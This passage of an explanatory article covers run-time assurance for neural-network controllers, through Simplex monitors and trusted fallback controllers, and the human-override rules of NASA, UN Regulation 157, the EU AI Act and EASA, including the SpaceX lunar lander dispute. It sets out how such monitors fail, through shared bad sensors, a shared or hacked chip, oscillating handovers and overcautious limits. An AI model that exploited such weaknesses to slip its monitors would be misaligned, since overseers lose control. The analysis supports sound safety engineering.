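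The biggest advantage of the Simplex design is that it makes safety easier to prove. Commercial aviation rules require engineers to show that catastrophic failures are "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test a network for that long. With run-time assurance, engineers mostly have to prove the safety of the monitor, the switch and the trusted controller, which are far simpler than the network. They can also retrain the network without repeating that proof, which matters when updates go out within hours, as they did on the X-62A.

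The proof covers a mathematical model, though, so the guarantee can fail when the model is wrong, as it was on the wet floor. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it. If a poor network kept triggering the switch, the system would be safe but would rarely finish its job.

### When the switch fails

A Simplex monitor has an easier task than the fault detectors for robot arms, many of which miss faults, because it doesn't have to recognise that the network is failing. It can let a failing network continue as long as the trusted controller could still recover. But it must watch the right quantities, and experienced engineers chose the wrong ones for the F-15's first set of limits. They found the mistake by inserting faults in a simulator.

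Bad sensors are a more serious problem, since the network, the monitor and the trusted controller may all rely on the same readings. Astrobee's two controllers shared a suspect position estimate, which did no harm because the robot could float in place. Auto GCAS could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if it had a bad reading of which way is up.

The designers of Auto GCAS therefore added checks for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range, and the system will not act if something it depends on has failed. These checks catch dead sensors and absurd readings, but a sensor that is wrong by a plausible amount can pass them. When a sensor does fail a check, the aircraft loses its protection. Independent sensors are a better solution, although they add weight and cost, and the monitor still needs a rule for choosing between them when they disagree.

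A related weakness is that the network and its backup may share a computer. Nesti and colleagues address this by putting the network in one isolated section of a chip and the monitor, trusted controller and sensor connections in another. If the network's software crashes, runs late or is hacked, the other section can keep working. This doesn't help if the sensors are wrong.

Limits can also be too cautious. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. Based on the results, the designers decided that Auto GCAS should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to pull up in time, by which point an alert pilot would already have acted. The designers ranked preventing collisions third among the system's requirements, after doing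 no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

That choice gives up some safety margin on each dive so that pilots will leave the system on. It works for Auto GCAS because the pull-up is short and predictable. Recovery is less certain for a car that may be on ice, or a robot near a person who might step either way, so these systems need a larger margin. They will have more false alarms, wherever the designers set the threshold.

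If the monitor returns control to a faulty network as soon as the system is safe, the network may push the system straight back to the limit, and the two controllers can alternate many times a second. Nesti and colleagues warn that this can make the system unstable. The usual remedy is to keep using the trusted controller until the system meets a separate condition or a person has looked at the problem.

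Limits can also conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace, and the best way to avoid one may lead into the other. Some designs deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. Others plan a single manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues say this costs far more to develop.

### A person picks the goal

People still have a role when switching is automatic. On Astrobee, software made the switch, which had to be fast, and an operator made the less urgent decision to try again.

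The same division of work can apply to the whole flight. Hobbs and colleagues describe drone software with separate layers for choosing tasks, planning a route, following it and keeping the aircraft stable, each with its own monitor and backup. A person could choose a new destination while trusted controllers in the lower layers steered the aircraft. The person would not need to understand the failed network or know how to fly.

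A spacecraft inspecting a satellite is a good example, because the person needs to supply only one number. With its engines off, the inspector can follow an ellipse around the satellite that is twice as long as it is wide. Its closest approach is half the width of the ellipse. If *a* is that distance and the inspector must stay at least 500 metres away, the monitor needs to check only that

*a* ≥ 500 metres

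An operator who enters 600 gets an ellipse 1.2 km wide and 2.4 km long. In the orbit used in one of Hobbs and colleagues' simulations, the inspector would complete this ellipse about once every 102 minutes. The trusted controller works out the speeds and thruster firings needed to reach it. If the operator types 60 by mistake, the monitor rejects the number before anything moves.

This is close to the remedy Tereshkova described, with an added check on the supplied parameter. If her account is right, a similar check could have helped on Vostok 6. Retrofire has to push against the direction of flight, so a program could compare the planned attitude with that direction and reject any attitude that would raise the orbit. It would miss smaller errors, such as an attitude a few degrees off or a burn that started a minute late, which would still bring the spacecraft down but in the wrong place.

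## What do safety rules require of human override?

NASA (2023) requires that a spacecraft's crew be able to bypass the automation as well as correct it. This requirement is part of its standard for human-rating, the process of certifying that a spacecraft can safely carry people. A spacecraft whose crew could only enter new data, as Tereshkova said she did, would not meet the standard. Regulators of cars, AI systems and aircraft have different requirements. A rule may require a control, such as a stick or an off switch, or set a response time. It may also require proof that people can use the control successfully, which is harder to provide.

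### What a NASA crew must be able to override

NASA requires crew control wherever it is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. Astronauts don't have to be able to operate every part. In NASA's example, a person probably couldn't work the valves that meter propellant to an engine one by one, but a throttle that moves them together gives the crew the same control over thrust.

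Under NASA's rules, the crew must also be able to "manually override higher level software control and automation", such as automatic aborts and mode changes, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.

The standard goes further for steering. A spacecraft's guidance software calculates where the craft should go, and its flight control system converts this into commands for the engines and thrusters. NASA requires at least that the crew can bypass the guidance software and use the flight control system to fly any path the craft is capable of. A screen that offered only landing sites chosen by the guidance software would not be enough. The most robust arrangement is a second, independent flight control system, which would also let the crew bypass faults in the first.

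The difference between these two arrangements would matter with a learned controller. If a neural network chose the path and conventional software controlled the thrusters, bypassing the guidance would also bypass the network. But if a network controlled the thrusters, as one controlled InnoCube's reaction wheels, the commands of a crew with only the minimum form of manual control would still pass through it.

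NASA makes an exception for the atmospheric part of a launch, roughly the first 100,000 feet. A rocket there has to stay so close to its planned path and attitude that a pilot could only copy what the guidance software was already doing. The rule also doesn't apply under parachutes, when there is nothing to steer. If the spacecraft detects that its rocket is about to fail catastrophically, it must start the abort automatically because a person would take too long. The crew and ground control must also be able to start an abort, since they may have information the automatic system lacks.

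These requirements don't specify how quickly a crew must be able to take over, but they do include some proof that the controls are usable. The craft's handling must get a rating from 1 to 3 from pilots on the Cooper-Harper scale, which the F-15 pilots used, and engineers must check in a cockpit that the displays and windows give the crew enough information. The required rating applies only when no failure has degraded the flight controls. A crew that takes over from faulty guidance in an otherwise healthy craft should therefore get good handling, but a crew with a damaged thruster may not.

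NASA also treats the crew as a possible source of faults. The spacecraft must survive at least one accidental action by an astronaut or ground controller, even after one of its systems has failed. This rule would not have covered Lyakhov's restart of the engine on Soyuz TM-5, because he did it deliberately.

### The dispute over SpaceX's lunar lander

NASA has hired SpaceX and Blue Origin to build landers that will take astronauts to the Moon. The agency's Inspector General published *NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts* (IG-26-004) on 10 March 2026. According to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026), NASA requires the option of manual control in all phases of flight, and the auditors found that the agency and SpaceX disagreed about whether the company's Starship lander would provide it. The exception for launches through the atmosphere does not apply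 at the Moon, which has almost no atmosphere.

The disagreement seems to be about how much control is enough. ArcaMax reported that, according to the auditors, the two sides differed on whether SpaceX was meeting the "intent" of the requirement, which suggests that the company considers its offering sufficient. The Space Review's *The Mars Tax* similarly describes a dispute over whether the crew would have enough manual options.

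SpaceX and NASA had a similar argument about Crew Dragon, the capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX first wanted touchscreens with only a few flight commands, while NASA wanted something like joysticks. They settled on touchscreens that let astronauts fly the capsule by hand, according to an article quoted in The Silicon Graybeard's *NASA doesn't like SpaceX HLS Manual Controls* (2026). Under the human-rating standard, the range of commands matters more than the device, so a touchscreen could qualify if it let the crew fly any path the lander can, while a joystick that allowed only small changes to the automatic landing point might not.

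NASA's own tracking showed a "worsening trend" in the risk from manual control. The auditors worried about the approaching critical design review, after which design changes become slow and expensive. If NASA and SpaceX had no concrete solution by then, automation might become the only way to land, or SpaceX might have to redesign the controls late. The auditors thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask NASA to waive the requirement in order to stay on schedule.

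*NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* recounts that NASA earlier gave SpaceX a manual control waiver for Crew Dragon, but by then the company had flown the cargo version for years. Starship will have no comparable record of landing on the Moon. The Dragon waiver presumably covered only part of the requirement, since astronauts can fly the capsule by touchscreen. The auditors recommended that NASA review that waiver for lessons that apply to the landers. NASA agreed, but this doesn't commit SpaceX to any particular control.

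Blue Origin had not yet made its key decisions about manual control, so nobody could say whether its lander would do better.

The disagreement with SpaceX was still open in May 2026, when NASA's Office of Inspector General described it again in *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon*. In July, the congressional auditor GAO reported that SpaceX was more than a year behind its original schedule for several key events, including the critical design review. Blue Origin planned to hold its own review in December. The delay gives SpaceX more time to agree on a design, but it also adds to the pressure for a waiver, because NASA still wants to land astronauts in 2028.

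*NASA Revises SpaceX and Blue Origin Lander Plans* (Faleti, 2026) reports that NASA revised both companies' plans in October and added test milestones. According to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026), NASA will choose between the landers only when testing makes the choice obvious. NASA and SpaceX did not appear to have announced a settlement on manual control by early December.

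### Should astronauts be able to fly the landing?

The dispute is about automatic landing in general, with or without a neural network. There are good arguments for leaving the landing to the automation. Starship will stand 171 feet tall on the Moon, with the crew at the top, and the Inspector General's auditors fear that its momentum could tip it over on rough ground. Sensors can measure height, slope and sideways speed many times a second. An astronaut more than 100 feet above the landing legs would have a poor view of the ground beneath them and little room for error in any correction.

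SpaceX must also land a Starship on the Moon with nobody on board before it carries a crew. That flight will test the automation but not an astronaut's ability to take over. A crew that switched to manual control might therefore be relying on a system that, unlike the automation, had never been used to land there.

Manual control is also of little use to people who haven't practised. Payload's *US moon landers face risks from fire mass and prop transfer* reports that NASA was worried SpaceX's training facilities would not prepare astronauts to fly Starship by hand in an emergency. More training would solve this, but would take time that a late programme may not have. Creech, in *NASA's Human Landing System*, lists tests with crews in the loop and training from each company on its own lander, so NASA at least plans for astronauts to practise.

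The case for manual control starts with Apollo. The Space Review cites the Inspector General's finding that crews used manual controls in all six landings. This doesn't show that six automatic landings would have crashed. Apollo's computer also couldn't detect boulders, whereas a modern lander can carry sensors that map the ground. A stronger argument is that a crew may be able to handle a fault that nobody foresaw. This matters because NASA would be unable to rescue astronauts stranded in space or on the Moon, according to NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*.

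An automatic abort could deal with some of the same faults by taking the lander back to orbit. NASA requires landers to be able to abort a descent without help from Earth, and aims for this to work throughout the descent. But an abort that relied on the faulty software or sensors might fail too.

Whether manual control makes a landing safer depends on three probabilities. Let *f* be the chance that the automation fails, *s* the chance that the crew then saves the landing, and *h* the chance that having manual control causes a loss that would not otherwise have happened. Manual control is worth having if

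*f* × *s* > *h*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the automation fails in one landing out of 50 and the crew can save half of those landings. Manual control then prevents a loss in one landing out of 100. If it causes a loss in one out of 200, the crew is safer with it. But if engineers improve the automation until it fails in only one landing out of 1,000, manual control prevents a loss in only one out of 2,000 but still causes one in 200, so the crew would be safer without it.

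Nobody knows *f* for a new lander, and one successful uncrewed test wouldn't establish it, because automation that failed one time in ten would still pass 90% of the time. NASA describes a long-running argument between people who would let designers prove that a system is reliable and people who would prescribe features such as manual control. The agency still prescribes some features because it can't validate the reliability calculations. That seems the better choice for the first crewed landings, provided the astronauts get enough practice. The case for a waiver would strengthen as the lander built up a record, as Dragon did.

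### Ten seconds on the road

Road regulators set a response time. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, at up to 130 km/h, while the driver does something else. When the car issues a takeover request, it must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a controlled stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It may begin the stop immediately if it has a severe fault.

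At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. It then needs about another 160 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for this stop. When the system can predict that its automation will have to end, for example at a motorway exit, it must issue the takeover request early enough to stop before that point even if the driver does not respond. At 130 km/h, that means at least 520 metres ahead.

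Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to respond, but much less than the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers in one simulator study needed to steer steadily again. To compensate, the regulation requires the car to stop if the driver does nothing, but this gives less protection when a driver responds quickly and then steers badly. The approval tests mainly cover the car's takeover requests and automatic stop, rather than whether a sample of ordinary drivers can regain control.

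Drivers can also take over without a request by steering or braking, but the car may reduce or ignore their input if it detects that this would cause an imminent collision. NASA similarly makes an exception when switching to manual control would be dangerous, but in the car, software makes that judgement on the spot. If the car's sensors are wrong, the software could block a correction the driver needs to make.

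The UN's newer rules for automated driving systems, drafted for a vote in June 2026, also cover vehicles with no driver, which must reach a safe state by themselves. Manufacturers have to present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe, and keep monitoring the vehicles on the road. If a design still relies on a person as its fallback, the safety case has to cover the handover. This approach suits many more kinds of vehicle than a fixed ten-second rule, but it depends on regulators being able to spot a weak argument.

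### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, and avoid trusting it too much. They must also be able to disregard or override its output, and to bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a button or similar procedure. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

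The article therefore requires controls, but it sets no response time and requires no trial in which people must recognise a failure and recover from it. A company must show that its design allows effective oversight, and technical standards and regulators will largely determine how convincing its evidence must be.

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own safety laws, though the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The article would apply directly to a learned controller that served as a safety component in an electricity supply. A stop button may be hard to provide there, because supply and demand must stay in balance after the controller is switched off. The safe state would have to include a fallback that could take over control of the grid.

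Article 14 was due to apply to such systems from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

### Machine learning in aircraft

European aviation rules already cover ordinary autopilots in large aeroplanes. Each pilot must have a control that quickly disconnects the autopilot. The manufacturer must also show that trained crews can use the cockpit equipment to do their jobs safely, which comes closer than Article 14 does to requiring proof that a takeover will work.

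In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning that sorts systems by how much authority people keep. At level 1, the AI helps a person who makes the decisions. At level 2, it can also make decisions and carry them out, while a person supervises and can step in. The guidance does not yet cover level 3, where people supervise little or not at all. In November 2025, the agency proposed more formal specifications based on this work.

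The agency asks developers to decide what explanation a user needs and when, based on the urgency of the situation, and to warn people about unsafe conditions early enough for them to act. It doesn't set one response time for all these systems, which is sensible because a controller that helps plan a route can leave a pilot minutes to respond, while one that moves the tail surfaces may leave no time for an explanation and would need an automatic backup.

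### A control people can use

| Rule | Does it demand a control? | Does it set a response time? | Does it demand proof that people can use the control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's human-rating standard | Yes | No | Partly, through pilots' ratings, mostly without failures that degrade handling |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes | Yes, normally at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop | Only to a limited extent |
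| Newer UN rules for automated driving | Only where the design gives a person a role | No single figure | Through the safety case, where a person has a role |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Yes | No | It requires effective oversight but prescribes no trial |
| European aviation rules and guidance | Yes, for autopilots and AI at levels 1 and 2 | No single figure | Yes for cockpit equipment, but the machine learning guidance isn't binding |

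The Boeing 737 MAX would have passed a rule that required only an override control, since its pilots had the cutout switches. Requiring a response time would not have been enough either if Boeing had tested it without the alarms that accompanied the real fault. For a lunar lander, a test like the one the NTSB recommended after the crashes would put astronauts in a realistic simulator, introduce faults without warning them, and count how often they landed or aborted safely.
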